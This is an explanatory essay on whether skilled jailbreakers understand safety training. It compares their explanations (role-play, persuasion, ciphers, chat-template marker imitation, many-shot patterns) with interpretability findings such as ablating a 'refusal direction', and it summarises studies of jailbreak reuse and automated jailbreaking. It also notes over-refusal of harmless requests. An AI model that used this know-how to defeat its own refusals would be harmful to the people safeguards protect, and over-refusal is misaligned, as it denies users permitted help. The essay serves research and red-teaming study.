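# Do jailbreakers understand safety training? Practical skill compared with mechanistic accounts of refusal

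## Refusal, jailbreaks and how researchers look inside a model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its safety training should make it refuse. Some people are very good at writing jailbreaks, whether for fun or for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures, usually so that its developer can fix them. Many jailbreakers also have explanations of why their attacks work, based on long conversations with the models. They might say that the model got caught up in a character or gave way to an argument. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal computations of neural networks, have developed their own explanations by measuring and altering those computations when a model refuses and when a jailbreak succeeds. If someone can reliably defeat a model's refusals, do they know how refusal works?

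### How a model learns to refuse

A chat model starts out as a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of web text. A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplied the right name, then continued with unrelated fragments, including a note on internet gambling law. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, answered in two sentences and stopped. Developers call this further training post-training, and it includes safety training.

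Safety training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects prompts, writes or generates a good response to each, and adjusts the model's weights so that those responses become more probable, one token at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

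Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the target response, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula has no term for harm, so the model learns safety from the data $\mathcal{D}$, which mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts whose target response is a refusal. Judging by earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, making refusals about 5% of the mix is often enough to get safe responses to most harmful prompts.

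Preference optimisation usually follows. Here the training data hold two responses to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model on such comparisons, so that it can score any response. The chat model then learns to produce high-scoring responses, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point:

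$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The score is $r$, the term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's output probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and learns directly from the pairs. Lambert explains that RLHF, unlike the supervised stage, works on whole responses and also shows the model what to avoid. For safety, that means harmful answers. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes one way to get the pairs. The model answers each harmful prompt three times, and if it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred response and the unsafe answer the rejected one. Developers can also train a model on written-out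 reasoning that justifies each safety decision. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compare this method with the other two in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*.

Adding a training stage does not always make a model safer. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model family, released checkpoints from each stage, and *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports how often each one gave unsafe answers to SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. In the branch trained for ordinary instruction-following, the rate fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after DPO, and was 3.9% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. The checkpoints differ in training data as well as method, so the figures do not isolate the effect of either.

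Whatever the training method, the developer specifies which responses are right, and optimisation finds some internal way of producing them. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) illustrates how this can go wrong with two questions, one about how to shoot someone and the other about where to shoot a good photo. The model should refuse the first and answer the second, but if training has attached refusal to the word "shoot", it will refuse both. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls the cues in the training data that come to elicit refusal "refusal triggers", and traces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, to triggers that are not themselves harmful.

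So even the people who carry out the recipe cannot tell from it what mechanism they have produced. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that humans specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". Understanding how safety training works can therefore mean knowing the procedure or knowing the mechanism it produces. A jailbreaker who explains why an attack succeeded is making a claim about the mechanism.

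### The chat template

A model receives a conversation as a single string of tokens. Developers define a chat template to separate the speakers. It typically consists of a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's text, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then begins to generate. Chat software adds the markers, so most users never see them.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call the template tokens after the user's text the post-instruction tokens. These tokens are the same for every request, harmful or harmless, and the model processes them last before it starts its reply, so they are a natural place to look for whatever makes it refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish the last token of the user's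 instruction from the last post-instruction token. Information about the entire request can be present at either position.

### The main families of jailbreak

In a role-play attack, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character or within a fiction to which the usual rules do not apply. A persuasion attack rewords a harmful request using techniques that people use to persuade each other. An encoding attack puts the request into a cipher, an odd spelling or another form that the model can still decode. An adversarial suffix is a string, found by automated search and usually meaningless to people, that defeats refusal when appended to a request. A many-shot attack fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying, and the model continues the pattern.

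Researchers also test jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts with a slot for the harmful request. A jailbreak template can draw on more than one of the families. It is unrelated to the chat template.

### A picture of the inside

Nearly all current chat models are transformers, a type of network built from a stack of layers. A transformer represents each token in the prompt as a point, like a point on a map but with thousands of coordinates instead of two. The point's starting position depends on the token, and each layer then moves the point. After the last layer, the model converts the position of the last token's point into a probability for every possible next token. A token's full list of coordinates is called its residual stream.

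Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write one layer's work as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the position after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the position after the attention step but before the MLP step. Each layer adds to what is already there, so the final position equals the starting position plus every move along the way. This is a great convenience for research, because one can ask how much each component contributed to a given shift.

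Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, mixes information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the token's point. The weights sum to one, so a head that attends more to one stretch of the prompt attends less to the rest. Attention is also why the last few points can hold information about a request that came much earlier. The MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) transform each point separately and often retrieve stored facts.

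On a map, north-east is a direction even though neither axis runs that way, and anyone can measure how far north-east a point lies. Researchers often treat a concept as a direction in the residual stream in just this sense. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present, and the measurement is a simple product, $\phi^\top h$, of the direction $\phi$ and the position $h$. To find a candidate direction, Arditi and colleagues ran a model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations (the internal numbers that an input produces) for each group, and subtracted:

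$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They repeated this at every layer and every post-instruction token, then chose the single vector that worked best in tests on further prompts. This vector is the "refusal direction". Researchers work on the assumption that a concept has a direction, and Barez and colleagues call this assumption a useful approximation. Some concepts seem to have curved or scattered representations. Even a direction that controls refusal well may be only one of several structures in the model that affect refusal.

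### Four tools and what each can show

Suppose a researcher suspects that some direction carries the difference between the question about shooting a person and the question about shooting a photo.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researcher runs the model on many harmful and harmless requests, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and trains the probe to predict from them alone whether each request was harmful. In the simplest version, the prediction is $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the activations, the probe learns $W$ and $b$, and the function $g$ turns the result into a label. If the probe does well on requests outside its training set, that is evidence that something in the activations correlates with harmfulness.

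Ablation removes something and records what changes. To ablate a direction, the researcher subtracts from each activation whatever part of it lies along that direction:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the direction scaled to length one. On the map, every point slides until its north-east reading is zero and otherwise stays where it was. Arditi and colleagues do this at all layers and all tokens, so that no later layer can write the direction back in. It is equally possible to ablate a component, for instance by replacing the output of an attention head with zero or with its average. If the model stops refusing, then its refusals depended on the part that is now missing. A null result is harder to read, since the same information may reach the output by another route.

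Steering does the opposite and adds a vector, $\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model now refuses to recommend a spot for photographs, adding the vector was enough to cause the refusal, but this does not show that ordinary refusals arise in the same way. Barez and colleagues warn that a steering vector can affect several features at once or produce the behaviour through an unintended pathway, and that a vector found on one set of prompts may fail on another.

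Patching uses two runs of the model. The researcher saves an activation from the run on one prompt, writes it into the run on another prompt at a chosen place, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The effect of a component $S$ is

$$s_S(x) = M\left(f(x)\right) - M\left(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]})\right)$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's normal output, $\tilde{h}_S$ is the activation brought in from elsewhere, and $M$ is a score such as the gap between the model's preference for a refusing first word and a complying one. For jailbreaks the obvious pair is a harmful request on its own and the same request inside an attack. If an activation from the plain run restores the refusal, the attack must have been doing at least part of its work by changing that activation. The choice of layer, component and position is up to the researcher, though, and a poor choice can miss the effect.

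Such experiments need a way to count refusals. Researchers often search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which is quick but doesn't distinguish a useful harmful answer from nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore used a second model, which its developer had trained to detect harmful content, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe.

### Why reading a concept does not prove its use

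Researchers use ablation, steering and patching to change a model's computation and observe the consequences. A probe leaves the computation unchanged and is trained separately, after the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, regards this separation as a main limitation of the method, because the probe may find information that the model does not use in its predictions.

He cites an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy. They trained models on data in which some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so tracking it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations. A network can evidently carry information that its task doesn't require.

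A probe can also detect a feature other than the concept it is meant to find. In an experiment in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022), the representation did not contain the concept at all. When the concept was uncorrelated with the feature that was present, the probe scored about 50%, no better than guessing, but its accuracy rose as the correlation increased. The same problem can arise in refusal research. If the harmful prompts in a dataset mention weapons more often than the harmless ones do, a probe that detects talk of weapons will look like a probe for harm. Questions like the photographer's are a useful check because they are harmless but contain the suspicious word.

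For these reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then confirm by intervening. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives an example of such an intervention. It breaks activations into many separate features and ranks them twice, by how closely they match the probe and by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Ablating the features that ranked high on both flipped the model's output much more often than ablating the same number of features that mattered only to the probe.

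The same standard applies to a jailbreaker's explanation, such as the claim that a model complied because it treated a request as fiction. A probe that detects fiction in the activations would show that this information was available to the model. To show that the information caused the model to comply, someone would have to remove it from the activations, leave the prompt unchanged, and see whether the model then refuses.

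## What jailbreakers know and how they explain their successes

The most detailed record of how jailbreakers think is *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), a study based on interviews with 28 people who had been getting language models to break their rules. The researchers held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. They started with the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included machine learning engineers, a penetration tester, students, an artist and someone who worked in inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, and two had no education beyond high school. Some worked at companies such as Microsoft and Google, so there was some overlap between jailbreakers and AI researchers from the start.

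The interviewers asked people to share their screens and attack a model while talking through what they were doing, hoping to draw out knowledge that people use but don't usually put into words. They then built categories from the transcripts, a method sociologists call grounded theory. Because the method is meant to find the range of views, Inie and colleagues mostly avoid counting how many people held each one. Their study is good evidence of which explanations were in circulation but weak evidence of how common each was.

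### Strategies that last and techniques that don't

The interviews yielded 35 techniques, which fall under 12 strategies in five groups. Language strategies change the form of a prompt, for instance by writing it as code or in an encoding. Rhetorical strategies use the kinds of persuasion that work on people. "Possible worlds" strategies describe a setting with different ethics or physics, and "fictionalizing" strategies borrow an existing genre or character. The last group, stratagems, includes asking for fresh responses until a good one turns up and asking the model for advice on the attack. The study covers only attacks that people write by hand, so it leaves out adversarial suffixes.

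Techniques went out of date sooner than strategies. Participant 28 said another jailbreaker, Riley Goodside, had remarked that classic prompt injection, in which a user's text overrides the developer's instructions, didn't seem to work on Anthropic's model. Participant 28 wondered whether the technique had lasted only from early to late 2022. By the time the study came out, many of the techniques that people had demonstrated no longer worked on the most popular models. Inie and colleagues attribute this partly to the community's openness, since developers can read its posts too. Participant 28 predicted that attacks exploiting real ambiguity about which responses are appropriate would outlast attacks that simply tell the model to ignore its instructions.

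*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, most of them by experienced red-teamers attacking deployed safeguards. Nineteen use ciphers to disguise the prompt and the reply. The other nine use techniques such as role-play, prompt injection and adversarial suffixes. Encoding, role-play and prompt injection all appear in the interviews from three years earlier, so these older strategies are still in use. The forecast about ambiguity looks less accurate, given how many of the attacks use ciphers. But the collection contains only attacks that work as fill-in templates, which excludes the long, improvised conversations where ambiguity might matter most.

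If individual prompts stop working over time, a jailbreaker who keeps succeeding must know something more general than a list of prompts. The interviewees disagreed about what that is.

### Intuition and alchemy

Participant 14 claimed "a fair amount of intuition of what it can and can't do", and said that much of the skill lay in snap judgments about which techniques would work. He wrote each prompt as if for a diligent person with perhaps a high school education who wasn't allowed to ask questions, then looked for problems in the output and worked backwards to fix them. Inie and colleagues compare this to what Donald Schön, a theorist of professional practice, called reflection-in-action, where someone forms and tests hunches while doing the job. Using this method doesn't require a view about what happens in the model's layers, since picturing a diligent reader can improve a prompt even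 if it is a poor description of the network.

Participant 19 said he didn't understand what he was doing: "you're just messing around with things you don't understand." Others had spoken of a toolbox of techniques, but he objected that people know what a tool is for, and said he had something more like a "pile of powders and potions". Some participants called the activity alchemy, scrying or spellcasting, and Inie and colleagues included an "alchemist mindset" in their definition of red-teaming. Participant 19's professed lack of understanding was not due to a lack of schooling. He had a doctorate, while Participant 17, whose highest qualification was from high school, offered some of the most specific explanations in the study.

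There were also practical reasons to be cautious about explaining a success. Most participants kept no structured record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. Chat models' output is also partly random, so the same prompt can fail and then succeed. Participant 16 described people who regenerate a reply a hundred times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic. One success after a change of wording is therefore weak evidence that the new wording caused it. Participant 24 once told a model that he was trying to do the right thing, and it complied. "Maybe it's reverse psychology," he said. "Anyway, it seems to have worked."

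Some people ran more controlled tests, using a model with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, which come before the conversation) that they had written themselves. They then knew exactly which rule they were trying to break and could see how the model prioritized different instructions. Participant 26 compared knowing the prompt to knowing the model's weights. That overstates what the prompt shows, since even the full text of a conversation reveals nothing directly about the model's activations. But such tests can at least distinguish an attack that broke the rule from one that got around a rule the attacker had only imagined.

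### How far people get without technical training

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied jailbreak attempts by less specialised people. They recruited 92 participants through social media and word of mouth, and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. They classed the half who rated themselves 5 or below as novices and the other half as experts. Every participant had to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. They could make as many attempts as they liked, but each had to fit into a single exchange. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

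People with little knowledge of jailbreaking often succeeded, but experts were more likely to get detailed answers and to succeed several times, while some novices failed at every attempt. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Of the 46 novices, 39 began by simply asking for the fake story, which never worked. Only 11 experts started this way.

It is less clear that the experts understood more about why jailbreaks work. Forty-one of them imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, and they often reused the same keywords and character names. The novices' prompts were more varied. Some novices disguised the request as a way of protecting someone, which the researchers had not seen before, and everyone who tried this got at least one detailed answer. Participants rated their familiarity with jailbreaking, not with neural networks, and part of the experts' advantage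 may have come from knowing more of other people's prompts. Few participants rated themselves 8 or above, so the study provides little evidence about the very best jailbreakers.

Two ideas from a survey after the experiment show that a plausible explanation can be a poor guide. One participant suggested offering the model a choice between the real request and a much worse one, so that it would choose the lesser evil. Another idea was to move from a harmless request to the harmful one in small steps. When Yu and colleagues tried the forced choice, the model refused both requests, and they suggest that adding the worse one only made refusal more likely. When they tried the gradual approach, it failed halfway, once the request became more obviously malicious. These tests were limited, and Participant 24 had said in the earlier interviews that gradual escalation worked for him. The explanation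 that a model can be led along step by step fits both his success and the failed test, but it doesn't indicate when the method will fail.

Yu and colleagues also studied jailbreaks that worked on a wide range of requests, changing one element at a time. Renaming the fictional AI made little difference to the success rate, so anyone who thought the famous names had some special power was wrong. Removing either the description of the AI's evil character or the statement that it never refuses cut the rate by almost half. A jailbreaker could find this out by running many prompts and counting the results, without access to the model's activations.

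Finally, they built a system that worked without a human jailbreaker. One language model rewrote prompts according to fixed instructions, another scored how harmful the replies were, and the loop ran for up to 100 rounds. The system was given 766 prompts that had failed in the human study and turned 729 of them into successful ones. The researchers had used what they learned about effective prompts to choose the rewriting instructions, so the system started with some human knowledge but needed only trial and error after that.

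### Copying an attack without its explanation

Jailbreakers also learn from each other, and they can pass on a working prompt without explaining why it works. In *What Victims Take Away*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured this in Tensor Trust, an online game. Each player writes instructions telling a language model to guard a virtual bank account, and other players submit text to try to make the model reply "access granted". An account's owner can read every attack on it, the model's reply and the result. The game's log has 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024.

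For each attack a player received, Chen and colleagues selected about five comparison attacks that were circulating among similar players at the same time but never reached that player. When an attack beat a player, that player used it against someone else within a week 10.0% of the time. Players used only 0.03% of the comparison attacks within a week. The researchers counted an attack as reused only if its text was identical apart from capitals and spacing.

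Attackers also succeeded more often when they copied. Texts that they had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in this part of the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones. These texts worked 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts that the attacker was the first to submit. The gap is partly due to selection, since players mostly pass on what has already worked. Some of the most widely reused texts contain long blocks of a single repeated character, which offer few clues about how the texts work.

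Players copied near-misses much less often than successes. In a near-miss, the model began with "access granted" but carried on talking, which the game scored as a failure. Players reused only 1.0% of these attacks, hardly more than the 0.72% for ordinary failures. Someone with a theory of the attack might see a near-miss as almost right and try a small repair. Some players apparently did this, since players became more likely to use a reworded version of an attack after a near-miss, by about as much as after a success.

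The log also records how owners responded to breaches. Those who returned within a week changed their defence in 78% of cases, and similar attacks became less successful against it. They may have diagnosed the weakness correctly, but they could equally have found a fix by trial and error, since they often ran the attack against their own defence. The log doesn't record what players believed. The game also doesn't test safety training, because the models were following instructions to guard an account. All of the models date from 2023. The evidence is strongest for the narrower claim that people can use an attack effectively when it comes with no explanation.

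### Psychology in more recent accounts

Jailbreaking has since become a paid occupation. Anthropic invited 405 people to the red-teaming programme in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Most said they had jailbroken models before, and some described themselves as full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting flaws. In San José, David McCarthy runs a group where almost 9,000 jailbreakers share techniques, according to *Ποιοι είναι οι AI jailbreakers* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima that draws on Guardian interviews.

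The same article describes Valen Tagliabue, who won HackAPrompt, a public jailbreaking contest with 30,000 entrants. He studied psychology and cognitive science, and LiFO's *«Βλέπω ό,τι χειρότερο έχει γεννήσει η ανθρωπότητα»* reports that he specialises in "emotional" jailbreaks, which use flattery, threats, affection or confusion to move a model past its limits. In Dnevnik.hr's *Napad koji ne izgleda kao napad*, testers at the security company Mindgard compare their work to psychology more than to computer science. Their chief executive says that they study models as interrogators study suspects, to find out which ones give way to flattery, pressure or persistence.

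These practitioners explain their successes more confidently than those who talked of spells and potions in 2022, though persuasion was already among the strategies in the interviews. There are only a handful of them, all quoted in news reports, and one heads a company that sells testing. Their language also fits some attacks better than others. Flattery, for example, seems to have little to do with the ciphers that make up most of the 2026 collection.

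Some of what jailbreakers say could be true even if the model has no psychology. A jailbreaker could accurately record that flattery works more often on one model than on another. Saying that the model complied because it felt flattered is a further claim about the cause. Tagliabue seems interested in causes too. To Vima reports that he now spends a growing share of his time on mechanistic interpretability.

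### Five claims about the inside of a model

Interviewees rarely stated their explanations as theories and often gave them as metaphors or asides. Most amount to one of five claims: that safety is a barrier, or that the model is misperceiving the request, being distracted, playing a role, or continuing a pattern. Each claim can be turned into a prediction about activations.

The most common metaphor in the interviews, the model as a fortress with walls to get around and guards to bypass, reflects the barrier claim. It implies that safety training adds a separate part to a network that can already produce the harmful answer. If so, researchers should be able to find and ablate that part, leaving a model that answers harmful requests and does everything else as well as before. A successful jailbreak should either leave the part inactive or keep its output from affecting the reply. Participant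 02 started to describe an "ethics layer" on top of the model, then corrected himself and said that developers had "baked" it in. The correction changes the prediction, because if refusal shares its machinery with the model's other abilities, ablating it should damage those abilities too. Some chat services also run separate programs that screen prompts and replies, so a jailbreaker who talks about getting past a filter may be describing the service correctly but not the model.

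The misperception claim is that the model still tends to refuse harmful requests, but the attack makes this one look harmless. Participant 28 said that many attacks put the request "in a context that is innocuous". If the claim is right, a probe for harmfulness should score the disguised request about the same as a harmless one, and patching in activations from the undisguised request should restore the refusal. If the model still represents the request as harmful and complies anyway, the claim is wrong. An attack's success alone can't settle this. For example, the novices who said they were protecting someone might have hidden the harm with their story, or given the model a reason to help despite it.

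Participant 17 described another kind of misperception, about who is speaking. Some attacks imitate the chat template's markers for the end of a user's turn, and he said that these get the model "to believe that the user input is over". If he is right, something in the model's activations should track whose turn it is, and these attacks should change it.

Several participants talked about distraction, in which the attacker surrounds the request with an unrelated task or context and the model loses track of what it should refuse. One possible mechanism is that attention heads give less weight to the harmful words than they do when the request stands alone. If so, restoring the original weights should restore the refusal. Information about the harm might still be present at the request's tokens but fail to reach the last tokens before the reply. Participant 10 gave a slightly different explanation,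 that the model was "associating the situation with this other set of priorities". That could happen with the attention weights unchanged, if another task had more influence on the next word, so an experiment that found no shift in attention would be evidence against the first explanation but not against his.

According to the role claim, the model follows the rules of a character or a story, and those rules permit what its own would forbid. The clearest difference from misperception is that the model need not be mistaken about anything. It could represent a request as thoroughly harmful and still write the reply of a villain who doesn't care. The claim predicts that the model would refuse if a researcher removed the character or the fiction from its activations. Yu and colleagues' result on names suggests that if a role matters, the description of the character's conduct is what counts.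 But a statement that a character never refuses is also an instruction not to refuse, so their experiment cannot show whether the fiction added anything.

The continued-pattern claim is closest to how a base model works. Participant 10 said that he could usually get the output he wanted by giving some examples and "just having it continue with those examples". If the claim is right, the form and number of the examples matter more than their content. The model should become more likely to comply as examples are added, and components that copy or extend patterns from earlier in the prompt should cause this increase. Ablating those components should restore the refusal, even if the model represents the request as harmful throughout. Participant 14 made a related point, that sloppy questions get worse answers because bad questions on the internet tend to get bad replies. In that case the pattern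 comes from the training data, and a single cue in the prompt might be enough to trigger it.

The claims can overlap. Participant 17 described a safety check that asked a language model to judge prompts as a particular security-minded person would. People defeated it by continuing the story so that this person was no longer there to object. For the model, he said, the check was "nothing more than a narrative that it continued". This is both a role explanation and a continued-pattern explanation. Many attacks in the 2026 collection combine several strategies, so an explanation may be right about one part of a prompt and wrong about another. To compare the claims fairly, researchers need attacks that differ in only one element, or interventions that target one internal cause at a time.

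Participant 19 declined to explain his successes, which is a sixth attitude and implies no prediction about activations. He thought that calling it all magic helped people stay honest and kept them from believing their own hype about the models. An experiment on a model's internals could not prove him wrong, but it could show that he was too modest by finding that the cues he had learned to rely on are the ones that switch refusal off.

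## Three views on whether the skill is understanding

Suppose an experiment showed that Participant 19 was too modest. One person might conclude that he had understood refusal all along, and another that he had only been good at defeating it. They would agree about the model but disagree about what understanding is. Philosophers have argued over that for decades, using swimmers, pianists and storms as examples, and psychologists have measured how badly people judge their own understanding of household devices. Little of this work concerns language models, so anyone arguing that jailbreakers do or don't understand refusal has to borrow premises from research on other subjects.

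### The case that the skill is understanding

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked the "intellectualist legend", the view that knowing how to do something amounts to knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out his best-known argument, a regress. Suppose nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering some relevant truth. Considering a truth is itself something people do well or badly, so to do it well they would first have to consider another truth, and before that another, and they could never begin. Ryle concluded that intelligence can lie in the doing itself. He also argued more simply that no list of truths would immediately make a stupid player clever.

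If Ryle was right, Participant 14's snap judgments about which technique to try could be intelligent without any theory behind them, and someone who had read every paper on refusal could still be bad at jailbreaking.

The regress relies on a weak assumption, that people must deliberately consider a fact before they can use it. A driver who brakes at a red light uses her knowledge that the light is red without first deliberately considering it. If people can use facts in this way, the regress never starts. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson made this reply in *Knowing How* (2001) and defended a version of the view that Ryle had attacked. Part of their evidence is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" has the same form as "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper means knowing a fact that answers a question. On their account, as *The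 Metaphysics of Malfunction* summarises it, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if and only if she knows that some method is a way for her to ride one, and knows this "under a practical mode of presentation".

Stanley and Williamson include that last phrase to meet an obvious objection. A swimming instructor can point at a swimmer and correctly tell a beginner that this is a way she could swim too. The beginner now knows this fact but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that she doesn't know it in the practical way that swimmers do. Many philosophers find this obscure, and some suspect that it reintroduces the know-how that the theory was meant to explain. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it can't solve the problem, and Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, sees no reason to take the proposal seriously. Carlotta Pavese has tried to make the idea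 more precise by comparing a practical representation to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps small enough for the system to carry out.

Ryle would count a skilled jailbreaker's knowledge as an ability, while Stanley and Williamson would count it as a set of facts of the form "this is a way for me to get this model to comply". On either account, a jailbreaker can know how to get a model to comply without knowing why it complies. The Tensor Trust players whom Chen and colleagues studied, for example, could know that a text was a way to break into an account because someone had just used it on them, even if the text was mostly one repeated character.

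The most promising bridge between the two is a theory of explanation. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, starts from the textbook formula for the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire:

$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of length, $r$ is the distance from the wire, and $\varepsilon_0$ is a constant. The formula gives the strength of the field around this wire and shows how it would change if someone added charge or measured it from further away. A physicist can use the law behind the formula to work out what the field would be if the wire were a circle or a coil. The derivation also shows what makes no difference, such as whether the wire is copper or iron. For Woodward, answering a range of these "what if things had been different" questions is both necessary and sufficient for explanation.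 The answers needn't rest on a law of nature, so long as the relation behind them is invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some of the changes in question.

Woodward has to say which changes count, because some patterns allow prediction without explaining anything. A barometer falls before a storm, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, but nobody can prevent a storm by turning the barometer's dial. He therefore asks what would happen under an intervention. To test whether $X$ causes $Y$, an ideal intervention has to meet three conditions:

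- It is the only reason that $X$ changes.
- It affects $Y$, if at all, only through $X$.
- It is not correlated with other causes of $Y$.

Most of the following argument can be assembled from the work of Woodward, Ryle, and Stanley and Williamson, though none of them makes it. Explaining an outcome means being able to say how it would have differed under different conditions. Skilled jailbreakers can do this for many changes to a prompt, and they learned to do it by changing prompts and looking at the replies, not just by observing. Their answers hold across a range of requests, or they wouldn't keep succeeding. So they can explain why their attacks work. Smith (2014), in *Explanation, understanding, and control*, links explanation to understanding. In his account, a person understands why something happens if they have a successful explanation of it and can use it to form rational intentions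 under many different conditions. A jailbreaker who reads a refusal, works out what to change and changes it seems to fit this description well.

The argument is stronger than it may look, because a prompt is unusually easy to intervene on. The attacker controls every word and can try hundreds of versions. Still, ordinary jailbreaking often breaks Woodward's conditions. Someone who adds a fictional character to a prompt usually makes it longer too, and perhaps states that the character never refuses, so they can't tell from a success which addition mattered. Someone who tries a favourite new wording mainly on milder requests is also varying the severity of the request, which itself affects compliance. Yu and colleagues avoided the most serious of these problems by changing one element at a time.

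Whether a jailbreaker's experiment supports their explanation also depends on what they claim to be varying. If $X$ is the wording of the prompt, then editing the wording and counting the replies is the right experiment. If $X$ is whether the model has taken on a role, the edit must affect compliance only through the role, and nobody can confirm that from the conversation. Under Woodward's theory, jailbreakers can have real explanations that connect prompts to replies, but this doesn't support their claims about what happens in between.

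Sullivan's *Understanding* supports a more basic objection. Epistemologists widely agree that understanding why something is so involves abilities such as constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, so they have treated understanding as a kind of know-how. Sullivan replies that these are the cognitive abilities found in ordinary knowledge of facts, not the practical abilities found in know-how. If she is right, being good at attacking models can't itself be understanding. Even if she is wrong, the relevant know-how would be knowing how to explain refusals, not how to get past them.

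A defender of the jailbreakers can accept this by basing the case for understanding on their answers to questions and treating their success only as evidence that the answers are good. This makes the view more plausible but narrower. On this view, Participant 17, who offered specific explanations, understands safety training if those explanations are correct. Participant 19, who offered none, is a harder case. If he reliably picks the right change to make, he is in a sense answering a what-if question each time, but he does so by acting, and philosophers who follow Sullivan would probably not count that.

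### The case that the skill falls short

A sceptic can grant that jailbreakers know how to do something difficult but hold understanding to a stricter standard, such as the one the philosopher Alison Hills offers. In her account, people who understand why something is so can follow someone else's explanation of it and give that explanation in their own words. They can also infer the outcome from the cause and the cause from the outcome, both in the original case and in similar ones. Most of these abilities require a correct explanation, so a person who gets good results while believing a false one does not meet the standard.

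Katherine Hawley invented an example of such a person, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking annoys him. Joe doesn't mind the smoke, but he can't stand her tapping on her cigarette packet, which she does without noticing whenever she smokes. Susie therefore succeeds every time she tries, though she is wrong about the cause. Philosophers on both sides of the dispute about know-how agree that her reliable success isn't enough even for knowing how to annoy him, let alone for understanding why he is annoyed.

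A jailbreaker could be in much the same position. If someone always flatters the model and always asks for the reply in an unusual format, but only the format has any effect, they can keep believing in flattery after every success. Unlike Susie, the jailbreaker can save the whole prompt, including the effective part, and reuse it deliberately, and so may well know how to jailbreak the model. But both would go wrong as soon as circumstances separated the two factors, as would happen to Susie if she bought her cigarettes in a soft pouch.

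Even a pattern without exceptions can pick out the wrong factor. In *Explanation*, Woodward discusses the philosopher Wesley Salmon's example of a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does this becomes pregnant, so anyone who knew about the pills could have predicted that he wouldn't either, but the pills have nothing to do with it. Similarly, the famous character names that Yu and colleagues tested contributed little to the success of the prompts they appeared in.

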